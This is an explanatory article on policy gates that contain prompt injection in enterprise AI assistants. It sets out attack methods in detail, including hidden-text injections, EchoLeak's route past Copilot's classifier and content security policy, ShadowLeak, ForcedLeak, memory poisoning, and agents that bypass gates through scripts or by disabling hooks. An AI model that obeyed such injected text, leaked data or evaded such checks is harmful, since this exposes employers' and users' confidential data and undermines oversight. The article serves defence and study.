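# Policy gates on the actions of enterprise AI assistants: containing prompt injection when the model is fooled

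## Why should an assistant's language model be treated as an untrusted subordinate?

An enterprise assistant is a language-model application that reads an organisation's data and uses connected software to act at an employee's request, for example by searching a mailbox, opening files, writing a reply or sharing a document. Much of what it reads comes from outside the organisation, from suppliers, customers, job applicants and anyone else who has an employee's email address. Some of those people may write text intended to steer the assistant, and language models do not reliably resist such text. One answer is a policy gate, which lets the model only propose an action. A separate layer of software, which holds the organisation's rules, decides whether the action takes effect.

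### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model only produces text, so developers let it act by describing a set of functions and giving it a format for requesting them. Such a request, known as a tool call, is structured text that names a function and supplies its inputs, for example send_email with a recipient and a body. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described the simplest version, using a search as the example. Ordinary code scans the model's output for the agreed pattern, extracts the search terms, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt.

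*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, describes an agent's loop in six steps. The application first takes in the user's request and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It may then fetch background material from a database, and the model may reason about a plan. Next, the model writes a tool call, and the surrounding software, called the orchestrator, runs it. The result comes back to the model as more text, and the loop begins again.

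In a hypothetical attack, an employee asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary to a colleague. Normally the model would make two tool calls, one to open the document and a second, send_email, with the colleague's address and the summary. But this document also contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the company's internal price file and email it to an outside address. The employee can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the document. If the model complies, it makes two more calls, one to open the price file and one to send it. The harmful send_email call has the same form as the legitimate one, so an orchestrator that simply runs the calls it receives will run both.

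### Instructions and data in one stream

The model may comply because of the way it takes in text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an explainer for software teams, describes a conversation with a model as a single growing document. The user adds text, the model adds whatever continues the document best, and tool results are added too. Wang and colleagues describe one "context memory" that holds the developer's prompt, the user's request and the tool results side by side. Markers separate the parts, but the model processes them as one sequence, so text from a supplier can imitate text from the user. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that a model has no inherent notion of "data" or "instruction". It only predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one.

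Older technologies had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes the American telephone network of the 1960s, where callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone. This worked because the network carried its control signals on the same line as voices. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but this class of attack ended only in the 1980s, when a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of the form as a command.

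David C doubts that prompt injection will ever get an equivalent fix. Schneier gives part of the reason, which is that mixing data and commands also makes these models useful. For example, Willison wanted to ask an assistant to update his to-do list with the action items from a colleague's latest email, which it can only do by taking its tasks from the email. A model that ignored anything resembling an instruction in incoming mail would be safer but could not do the job. The same difficulty distorts tests of defences. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing the content an assistant reads, but fail on tasks that depend on it.

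### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application as a user. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the model reads, such as the supplier's document or a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the applicant for interview. Indirect injection is the bigger problem for an enterprise assistant because the attacker needs no account and no contact with the employee. Anthropic's *System Card* of September 2026, for its model Claude Fable 5.1, points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises them.

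Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though their own users bear the loss.

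Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In the invented case, the supplier cannot open the price file, but the employee can, and her assistant works with her permissions, so an ordinary access check would let the assistant open it. Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that organisations can reduce the risk and limit the damage but cannot remove the fault. He passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the price file when it opened the supplier's document.

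Willison also coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three powers that together make theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The invented case has all three, in the price file, the supplier's document and the email function. So does AgentFlayer, a security researchers' proof of concept described in *Agentic AI and Security*. In the demonstration, support requests from the public automatically become tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system. The attacker files a request with instructions to find strings that begin with the opening characters of a login token and post them in a comment on the ticket, where the public can read them. An employee can trigger the attack merely by using a model to browse tickets.

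Willison listed more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had shown such thefts, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak attack. The vendors mostly responded by closing the outward channel. Removing any one of the three powers greatly lowers the risk, and is sound advice for a programmer choosing which tools to connect. It helps less when the assistant needs all three to do its job, which is to read outsiders' mail, consult company files and send replies. The trifecta also doesn't cover every harm. For example, an instruction to delete the employee's mail can work without private data or an outward channel.

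### Why the model cannot guard itself

A rule in the system prompt, such as "never send internal files outside the company", cannot reliably stop prompt injection. The rule is text in the same stream as the attack, and the model that has to apply it is the component under attack. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) argues that an organisation cannot trust the model's plan, so the model cannot be responsible for enforcing limits on it. Labelling a tool result "for information only" has the same weakness, because the label is also text that the model may or may not follow. Models also vary from one run to the next, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so a rule that held in testing may fail on new wording.

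Training a model to resist prompt injection works better than asking it to in a prompt. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and this now works well. Anthropic reported Fable 5.1's results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on many different models. Attackers succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to office work, the rate was 0.0 percent even after 15 attempts. The best of the other developers' models had a rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24 and 53 percent.

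Those attacks are a fixed set, however, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain open to new ones. It therefore also published results against an attacker that learns. Gray Swan trained an attacking system on 40 coding scenarios, then let it make 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. The strongest version succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then switched on its probes, a filter that inspects tool results for likely injections before the model acts on them. The success rate fell to 12.80 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

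These figures need careful interpretation because real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Also, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came from a request that a separate safety classifier had diverted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is an impressive record for the newer model, but the product's customers may get answers from either one.

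Tests on office work are less reassuring than Gray Swan's fixed set. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that includes late-2026 models, plants attacks in long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Attacks succeeded in 2.4 percent of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent against Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to the model that scored so well on tool use. Across the 21 models in the original test, the figure was 34.9 percent. PromptArmor is a security vendor with a commercial interest in alarming numbers, as Anthropic has in reassuring ones, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the two tests use different attacks. PromptArmor derived its own from attack chains its researchers had found in real products, and an organisation cannot choose which kind its attackers will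 use.

Training and filters reduce the number of hostile proposals the model makes. They also force an attacker to experiment, and David C notes that the resulting failed tool calls can alert a security team early. But training and filters do not limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. Some commercial filters advertise a 95 percent catch rate, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep rewording until something gets through. Filters that look for known bad phrases are even weaker.

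### The model proposes and the gate decides

An action gate is a component outside the model that must approve each proposed action or sensitive output before it takes effect. It applies the organisation's policy on which actions are allowed, for whom and under what conditions. This design is possible because, as AWS stresses, the model cannot act on the outside world directly. Everything it does passes through an orchestrator that runs tools on its behalf, so a check there can stop a tool call whatever text produced it.

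Suppose the employee's company forbids sending internal files to outside recipients. The model proposes to email the summary to the colleague, and the gate allows it. The model then proposes to email the price file to the outside address, and the gate blocks it. The gate only compared the recipient and attachment with a rule, so it didn't have to find the white text or work out whether someone had fooled the model. It would also have blocked the call if the model had picked the wrong file by mistake, which matters because models also produce harmful actions with no attacker involved.

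The designer of a policy gate assumes that an attack has already succeeded. This replaces the usual question of how likely an attack is to succeed, whose answer changes with every new model and attack. David C states that the impact of an injection on an assistant with tools is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The designer therefore asks what the policy would let the supplier send if the supplier controlled the employee's email function. A rule that allowed internal files to go to anyone in the company's address book would fail this test, since the supplier is probably in the address book. If no workable policy reduces the remaining risk to a level the organisation can accept, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model at all.

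A stricter alternative is to fix the sequence of steps in advance and let the model fill in the text. AWS accepts this for well-understood workflows but objects that it loses the benefit of having the model choose the steps, and that the model's output can still carry an attack into any step that uses it. A gate lets the model plan freely and restricts only the effects its plan can have.

The idea took about three years to reach this form. In April 2023 Willison wrote that the best available defence was to require the user's approval for actions such as sending or deleting email, but he did not expect it to work well because people would learn to click "OK" to everything. In the same essay he proposed splitting the assistant's work between two models. One would have the tools and never see untrusted text, and the other would read the untrusted text and have no tools. Ordinary software, which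 he called the Controller, would pass material between them and carry out the actions. Willison called this solution "pretty bad", mainly because it was complicated to build and one mistake could undo it. A year later Schneier still expected defences to be piecemeal, with conventional access controls helping in some cases.

By the end of 2025, David C was advising developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, ordinary software that constrains what the system can do, than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He credited researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on that approach, earlier the same year. In 2026, when AWS explained the policy feature of AgentCore, its service for running such assistants, it said that anyone who wants defence in depth must treat the model "as an untrusted actor". AWS still allows for human approval of critical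 operations, but software now makes the routine decision that Willison had reluctantly left to a user clicking "OK", by checking every tool call that passes through the service's gateway against a written policy.

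## Which outputs have to pass through the gate?

A gate that checks every tool call can still miss data that leaves in the assistant's answer. The answer goes only to the employee who asked, but the program that displays it, usually a web browser, acts on parts of it. If the answer contains an image, the browser requests the image from whatever web address the model wrote. That address can hold any text after the server's name, and the server's owner can read that text in the server's log. In the invented case, the model could write an image address that contains the prices from the price file. Displaying the answer would then send the prices to the supplier without a tool call.

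This flaw is old and common. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) lists eleven products in which he found it, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Microsoft already had several controls in place to block such an attack.

### How EchoLeak got past Copilot's controls

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and chat history and adding relevant material to the model's prompt. Only employees can use it, but Aim Labs, the research team at the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the team's head, Ravia (2025), calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click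 on anything. She only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on the public record, points out that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out.

The email first went through a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them away from Copilot. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let them through. Ravia blames the failure on a shortage of realistic training examples. The email was also long and covered many subjects that employees ask about, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

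Once the email was in the prompt, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. The information could come from the chat history or from the documents Copilot had just fetched. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted outside text makes the model use trusted internal data without the user's consent.

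The next control was link redaction, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee could click them. But Markdown, the notation that models use to format text, has more than one way to write a link, and Microsoft's filter missed some of them. A link written in one of those ways reached the employee's screen, so the attack worked, but only if she clicked it.

The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser loads without a click. But the browser refused to contact the attacker's server because of Copilot's content security policy. Such a policy tells the browser which domains a web page may load images, scripts and other material from. Copilot's allowed images from more than two dozen domains, most of them Microsoft's.

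The researchers then searched the permitted domains for a service that would forward the request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found one in Microsoft Teams that didn't require an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's URL, which contained the stolen data.

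Copilot's source references might still have led the employee to the email afterwards. The email therefore included an instruction not to mention it, and the model complied.

Only the classifier depended on recognising the attack. Link redaction and the content security policy could have stopped the leak even with the model fooled, but they failed for ordinary engineering reasons. The redaction filter missed some forms of link, and the policy allowed whole domains regardless of what the services on them could do.

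### Dates, severity and known damage

Aim Labs reported the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June.

Its severity is disputed. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two scores on the standard scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 9.3, or "critical", and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or "high". Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the attack as easy. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component and also counted a small effect on data integrity.

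No one has reported a real attack. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral report, more cautiously, that there was no evidence of exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency's entry in the GCVE record also lists exploitation as "none".

### Checks on the answer

Reddy and Gujral recommend treating everything the model writes as untrusted until a policy gate has checked it. They propose several checks, and the details of EchoLeak give some idea of how much each would help.

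One defense is a list of allowed destinations. The gate follows any redirects and removes each link or image whose final address is not on the list. This would have stopped the plain version of the attack, but the Teams version would have passed a list that simply named Microsoft's domains. The list therefore also has to exclude services that fetch other addresses on request.

A restricted output format allows only a small set of harmless elements, such as headings and emphasis, and drops everything else, including notations its designers didn't anticipate. Microsoft's link filter, by contrast, removed only what it recognised as dangerous. An assistant that never needs outside images can drop them all. Rehberger reports that Amazon's assistant Q for Business likewise stopped rendering links after he found a leak. As a result, employees can no longer click through to a source.

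Secret scanning searches the answer for passwords, login tokens and personal details. It works for data in a recognisable format, but it can miss a plan to buy a competitor, which looks like ordinary text. An attacker can also evade the scan by having the model encode the data. Reddy and Gujral therefore suggest flagging long runs of random-looking characters and unusually long answers to short questions.

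They would also require answers to cite permitted sources and suppress material from untrusted ones. In EchoLeak, the model followed an instruction in the email to leave out its source, so this check needs software that tracks where data comes from without relying on the model.

The last proposal is a stricter content security policy, which acts in the browser if the earlier checks fail. It would block everything by default and allow only the addresses the application needs, with no wildcards. Copilot's policy had a wildcard that covered every SharePoint site, including one an attacker could set up. Reddy and Gujral would also send permitted requests through a proxy the organisation controls.

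Their paper includes a table that matches eight defences with six parts of the attack. It credits four of the defences with stopping the zero-click leak: lists of allowed or blocked addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that serves only images with a valid signature, and human review. The table is theoretical. One sentence describes its ticks as coverage "in our tests", but the authors state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments.

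Some entries also seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. In the table, the output gate fails to stop images that load automatically, but the gate described in the text drops disallowed images. The table also shows that using only internal sources by default fails to stop the leak, but according to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The table is still useful as a list of things to test.

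Timing matters too, as a second attack on Copilot showed a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned active content in the answer into plain text, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested an image in it. The request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia had published in 2025, so removing the Teams route had left another service of the same kind in place.

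In December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together named ReLeak, from Ravia's team, which is now called Cato AI Labs. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation stated that the environment where code ran blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. A check on images, which an organisation might reasonably have added after EchoLeak, would have missed two of the three new routes.

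### ShadowLeak and requests from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak the request started in the employee's browser, where a content security policy can at least apply. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that didn't use the browser. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and the web. An attacker's email told the agent to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and open a web page whose URL included them. The agent opened the page from OpenAI's servers, so the request bypassed the employer's network filters and browser settings, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

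The model refused the researchers' first, direct requests, and it sometimes searched for the suspicious address online when the email told it to open the address. The researchers eventually got it to encode the personal details before adding them to the address by claiming that this would protect the details. Radware reports that the attack then worked every time in repeated tests, though it doesn't say how many tests it ran. The software that made the request received only an encoded string, so a scan for names and addresses at that point would have found nothing.

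A list of allowed destinations would have worked better, and OpenAI already had one for images. Radware found no such limit on the addresses that the agent could open itself. A server blocked from receiving data through an image could therefore receive the same data when the agent opened a web page. Developers can easily make this mistake, because opening a web page looks like reading. A rule that lets an assistant read freely and checks only what it writes or sends would miss the leak. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

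### The Agentforce leak and the list of trusted URLs

A leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, shows what can go wrong with a list of allowed destinations. The security company Noma Security discovered the attack and named it ForcedLeak (The Hacker News, 2025). Many companies use a form on their website to feed enquiries from possible customers into Salesforce. An attacker put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, it also followed those instructions, looked up sensitive customer records and put them in the address of an image.

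The content security policy allowed that address because the domain had once been connected with Salesforce. The registration had since lapsed, so anyone could buy the domain for about five dollars. The policy worked as written, but no one had checked who owned the domains it listed.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, from 8 September, enforced a list of trusted URLs for its agents. The company said this would ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated", so the list covers both the requests an agent makes and the links it displays, which OpenAI had treated differently. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption. Agentforce Coworker, a related product, has a stricter default. It redacts all web addresses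 until an administrator adds them, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

The new list covers more outputs than the one the data leaked through, and each customer can keep its own list short. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid wildcards that cover sites where outsiders can post material, and to forbid images from a trusted domain unless the assistant needs to display them. Someone also has to review the entries regularly, or the expired-domain problem will return.

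### A classification of outputs to gate

An organisation can decide which outputs to gate by asking who could receive the data and whether it could undo the result. If a change is easy to reverse, logging it and correcting any mistake quickly may be enough, but the gate has to check an irreversible change before it happens.

| Output | Who can receive the data | Can the organisation undo it? |
|---|---|---|
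| Messages, including email, chat and calendar invitations | The recipients and anyone they forward it to | Rarely, once a message has reached an outsider |
| File sharing and permission changes | Everyone the new setting admits, possibly the whole internet | It can restore the setting but cannot recover copies |
| Links and images in an answer | The owner of the server in the address, directly or through a service that passes the request on | No, once the browser has requested the image or the employee has clicked the link |
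| Web requests by the assistant | The owner of the server | No |
| Writes to shared records | Everyone who can read the record, including customers or the public in some systems | Often, if the system keeps earlier versions, but readers may already have seen or acted on the change |
| Writes to the assistant's memory | Nobody at first, but a stored instruction can cause leaks in later conversations | It can delete the entry once someone notices it, but cannot recover data that has leaked |

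Plain text shown to the employee who asked is not in the table because it doesn't send data to anyone new, but it can still do harm. In a demonstration by Rehberger, hidden text in a Google document made the AI summary include an instruction to call a scammer's phone number, which a list of allowed web addresses would not block.

The categories also overlap. Chat programs such as Slack and Teams fetch a preview of any link in a message, so a message to a colleague can send data to an outside server before the colleague reads it. A gate that approves a message because of its recipient still has to check the links inside. Relying on employees to decide whether a link is safe to click is also risky. A flaw that Microsoft fixed in July 2024 allowed Copilot to produce a link with stolen data hidden in invisible characters, so the employee could not see what a click would send.

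Permission changes are easy to overlook because the tool call may contain no confidential data. Rehberger describes a ChatGPT plugin called Chat with Code, which had access to users' accounts on GitHub, a service for storing software. A web page with hidden instructions could make the plugin switch private code repositories to public. A scanner that checks for secrets would have found none in that request because it only changed a setting.

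Writes to shared records can expose data, as in the AgentFlayer demonstration, where the login token ended up in a comment that the public could read. They can also do damage without exposing anything. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* of August 2025 list agent actions that a person would now need to confirm because of the risk of prompt injection, including updating a customer's contact details, commenting on a case, cancelling an order and resetting a password. An employee can correct a changed email address in seconds, but cannot retrieve messages sent to the wrong person in the meantime.

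Writes to memory also have to pass through the gate, though this is less obvious because saving a note sends nothing to anyone. ChatGPT adds its stored memories to the prompt in later conversations, and in 2024 it saved them without asking the user. Rehberger used a prompt injection to store an instruction that made ChatGPT leak each later conversation through image addresses. This worked in the Mac and mobile apps, which lacked the image restriction that OpenAI had added to the web version. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that another attack on Copilot, since fixed, also relied partly on poisoned memory. If the gate lets such a write through, the attack can continue after the user deletes the original email or closes the web page.

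## Where must the gate sit so that nothing goes around it?

A complete list of outputs to check is of little use if the assistant can produce one of them in a way that skips the check. In the invented case, the gate blocks the send_email call that would have sent the price file to the supplier. But if the assistant can also run code, the model could write a script that connects to the mail server and sends the same file. A gate that inspects only email calls would not check the script's recipient against the company's rule.

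### The three requirements for a reference monitor

In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that checks every access to a protected resource. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson gave three requirements for one. It must run on every access, it must be protected from tampering by anything it controls, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

The first requirement, known as complete mediation, is that every tool call, web request and displayed answer from the assistant must pass the gate before it takes effect. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate called ARM that meets this requirement for tool calls by being the only connection between the model's software and the server that runs the tools. This depends on how the organisation sets up its systems as well as on ARM's code, because a second connection to the server would let tool calls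 bypass the gate.

A gate is tamper-proof only if neither the assistant nor an attacker steering it can change the policy, the gate's program or the setting that turns the gate on. ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and the agent cannot edit ARM's rules. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, say their gate meets this requirement only in part. It is a hook, a small program that the agent's software calls before each action, and it runs on the same machine as the agent. An agent that can run commands there can switch the gate off by editing the configuration file that installs the hook. The gate signs its log, so an auditor could tell if someone had altered the history, but signing doesn't stop the agent from switching the gate off.

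The third requirement favours short, predictable programs. ARM checks each call in four layers with fixed rules, and engineers can test each layer separately. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. Such proofs can show that the gate applies its policy correctly, but not that the policy is right or that the gate's information is true. For example, if an attacker has compromised the company directory, a lookup of a colleague's address may return the attacker's address, and the gate will approve the message because it satisfies the policy.

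### What a gate can see from each position

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and compared six places for a gate. It found that moving the gate from the model toward the data makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task and why the assistant is requesting the data. The table below adapts this comparison and adds the network as another place for a gate.

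| Position | What the gate can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between the application and the model | The prompt, the answer and each proposed tool call | The current state of files and permissions, and whatever a program does once it is running |
| Inside the agent's code | The task, the plan and the earlier steps | Agents built with other software, and actions that don't go through this code |
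| At a gateway between the agent and its tools | The tool, its inputs and the identity attached to the request | The answer shown to the employee, calls that avoid the gateway and, often, the purpose of the task |
| At the operating system | Programs, files and network connections on that machine, including those a script uses | The meaning of a message, and changes inside online services |
| At the network | The destination of each connection from the organisation's machines | The contents of encrypted traffic, unless the gate can decrypt it, and requests from a provider's servers |
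| Inside the service that holds the data | The operation and the file or record it affects | Often the person and the task behind the request |

Many products use a gateway, including AWS's AgentCore and Google's Agent Gateway. A gateway is easy to add to existing systems. *Mandato* (2026) describes one that requires no changes to the agents or the tool servers, because an administrator only has to change the address that the agents connect to.

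The assistant's answer doesn't pass through a tool gateway, however, so leaks like EchoLeak need a second check on the answer itself. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends defining the policy separately from the enforcement points, where the software intercepts an action and carries out the policy's decision. Several enforcement points can then share one list of allowed destinations, which would have helped against ShadowLeak.

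Sometimes the organisation can't install a gate. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an outside agent service that logs its agents' actions but provides no way to intercept them. The customer can look for violations in the logs, but by then an email, for example, has already been sent.

### Scripts that avoid the tool layer

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also warns that an agent able to run code could bypass whatever layer is in place by calling a tool's interface directly or starting another program. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change. For each rule, a coding agent produced five recordings of realistic work, two that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. One of the three broke it openly through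 a tool call, another moved the forbidden step into a script, and the last hid the step inside a file that looked harmless.

The researchers replayed the recordings against four gates. Three checked tool calls, using a language model, text patterns or records of where data had come from. The fourth, ActPlane, enforces rules inside the operating system. All four did about equally well on open violations. On hidden violations, the three tool-level gates scored close to zero because they checked only the innocent-looking command that started the program. They detected 34 to 40 percent of all violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2 percent.

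Zheng and colleagues designed both ActPlane and the test, and chose violations that tool-level gates were likely to miss. An assistant that can't run code has fewer ways to hide an action, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary office work. Still, the result is a good reason not to let an assistant run code unless it needs to.

Moving the gate into the operating system creates other gaps. In a second test, the researchers gave an agent 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks whose instructions called for harmful actions, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended in harm. ActPlane prevented the harm in 78 of these, or 74 percent, but it also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had ended safely without it. Some of the 28 failures were harmful chat messages or harmful text in a file, which the operating system can't distinguish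 from other text. Others were changes inside an online service, such as an upload or an edit to a database. Much of an enterprise assistant's work consists of messages and changes to online services, so a gate in the operating system can't replace a check on its tool calls.

A gate that reads every command can still miss an action that the agent spreads over several. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands without changing their effect and checked whether their gate still recognised them. It recognised all 20 commands wrapped inside another command. It missed all three cases in which the agent downloaded a program, made it executable and then ran it, because no single step was the forbidden action. *Kairos* (2026) describes another monitor on the host machine, which checks every event in both directions.

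### Credentials and identity

A script can send email only if it has a credential the mail server accepts, usually a login token. If the assistant's own process holds the token for the employee's mailbox, any code that process runs can use the token, so it has to stay behind the gate. *Mandato* describes a design in which the agent connects to the gateway as if the gateway were the tool server, and the gateway opens its own connection to the real server. That server accepts connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity with a cryptographic certificate. In the invented case, the script could still reach the mail server, but the server would reject the connection.

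This arrangement makes the gateway a valuable target, since it may hold the credentials for many systems. *Bounded Agents* (2026), whose design also keeps the session's authorisation in a gateway, advises leaving the underlying services' permission checks in place so that a mistake at the gateway doesn't expose files the employee herself could not open.

The gate also needs the identity of the person the assistant is acting for. Suppose that only the finance team may send price files to outsiders. If the gate took the requester's name from the tool call, the supplier's hidden text could cause the model to enter the finance director's name. Ordinary software therefore has to take the name from the employee's login session and attach it to the request where the model can't change it. The same applies to anything else the policy relies on, such as the confidentiality of a file. Surapani and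 colleagues warn against basing a decision on attributes "produced by the very model it governs".

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested this with an agent that managed files and stored instructions in memory. A model cannot tell from a stored instruction alone whether its claim to authority is genuine, so the researchers added a monitor outside the model that required valid signatures. The monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. In 1,350 trials, no file outside the agent's permitted scope was lost. The researchers describe these results as proof that the monitor works as designed, not as an estimate of how well it would resist attackers.

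The monitor was much less effective against requests that arrived through a properly authenticated channel. In 31 of 42 trials of the confused-deputy problem, the agent deleted files it had permission to delete. A verified identity lets the gate apply the right person's permissions, but it doesn't show that the person wanted the action.

### How Copilot Studio asks before each tool call

Microsoft documents one working interface of this type. An organisation can connect custom agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building platform, to a separate security service that approves or blocks their actions. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or software the organisation writes itself. The enforcement point is in Copilot Studio, which holds back the tool call. The security service is the policy engine, the part of the gate that decides whether to allow the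 call.

A service outside the agent would normally know little about the task, so Copilot Studio sends the context along with the call. According to the guide that Microsoft provides for developers, each request contains:

- the user's message, with recent chat history and the outputs of earlier tools where these are available
- the model's explanation of why it chose the tool, which is optional
- the tool's definition, including its name, its description and the inputs it accepts
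- the values that the agent proposes for those inputs, such as the recipients of an email
- identifiers for the agent and its organisation and, where available, for the user and the event that started the task

The identifiers and the conversation are in separate parts of the request, so the service doesn't have to take anyone's identity from the conversation. The service should give little weight to the model's explanation, since a hijacked model could write a convincing one.

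In Microsoft's example, a user asks the agent to email a customer named John Doe. After a tool looks up his address, customer@foobar.com, the agent proposes an email to it with a blind copy to hacker@evil.com. The service replies that Copilot Studio should block the action because the BCC field contains a noncompliant address.

A rule against all outside recipients would also have stopped the legitimate email, since the customer is an outsider too. The extra context lets the gate tell the two addresses apart, because the customer's address appears in the output of the earlier lookup, while the other appears nowhere in the conversation or the tool outputs.

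The reply can approve or block the call and give a reason, but it cannot remove the blind copy and let the rest of the email through. According to Microsoft's administrator guide, a blocked agent stops work and tells the user that it has blocked the message.

When Defender is the security service, Copilot Studio also checks with it before searching a knowledge source or starting a scripted conversation. Microsoft's security researchers illustrate this with an agent that processes all mail sent to an invoice address. An outsider's email contains hidden instructions to search the company's internal knowledge and send back the results. Defender blocks the search, so the confidential material never reaches the model. In another scenario, an insider edits a shared document so that the agent will read a file called transactions.pdf, which the insider can't open, and email its contents out. Defender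 intervenes later in this case, when the agent tries to send the email. The researchers describe these scenarios as realistic but give no figures for how often Defender catches such attacks.

### When the security service does not answer

Every gate needs a rule for whether to let an action proceed (fail open) or block it (fail closed) when the check breaks down. According to Microsoft's developer guide, the security service has 1,000 milliseconds to answer. If it takes longer, the agent runs the tool as if the service had answered "allow".

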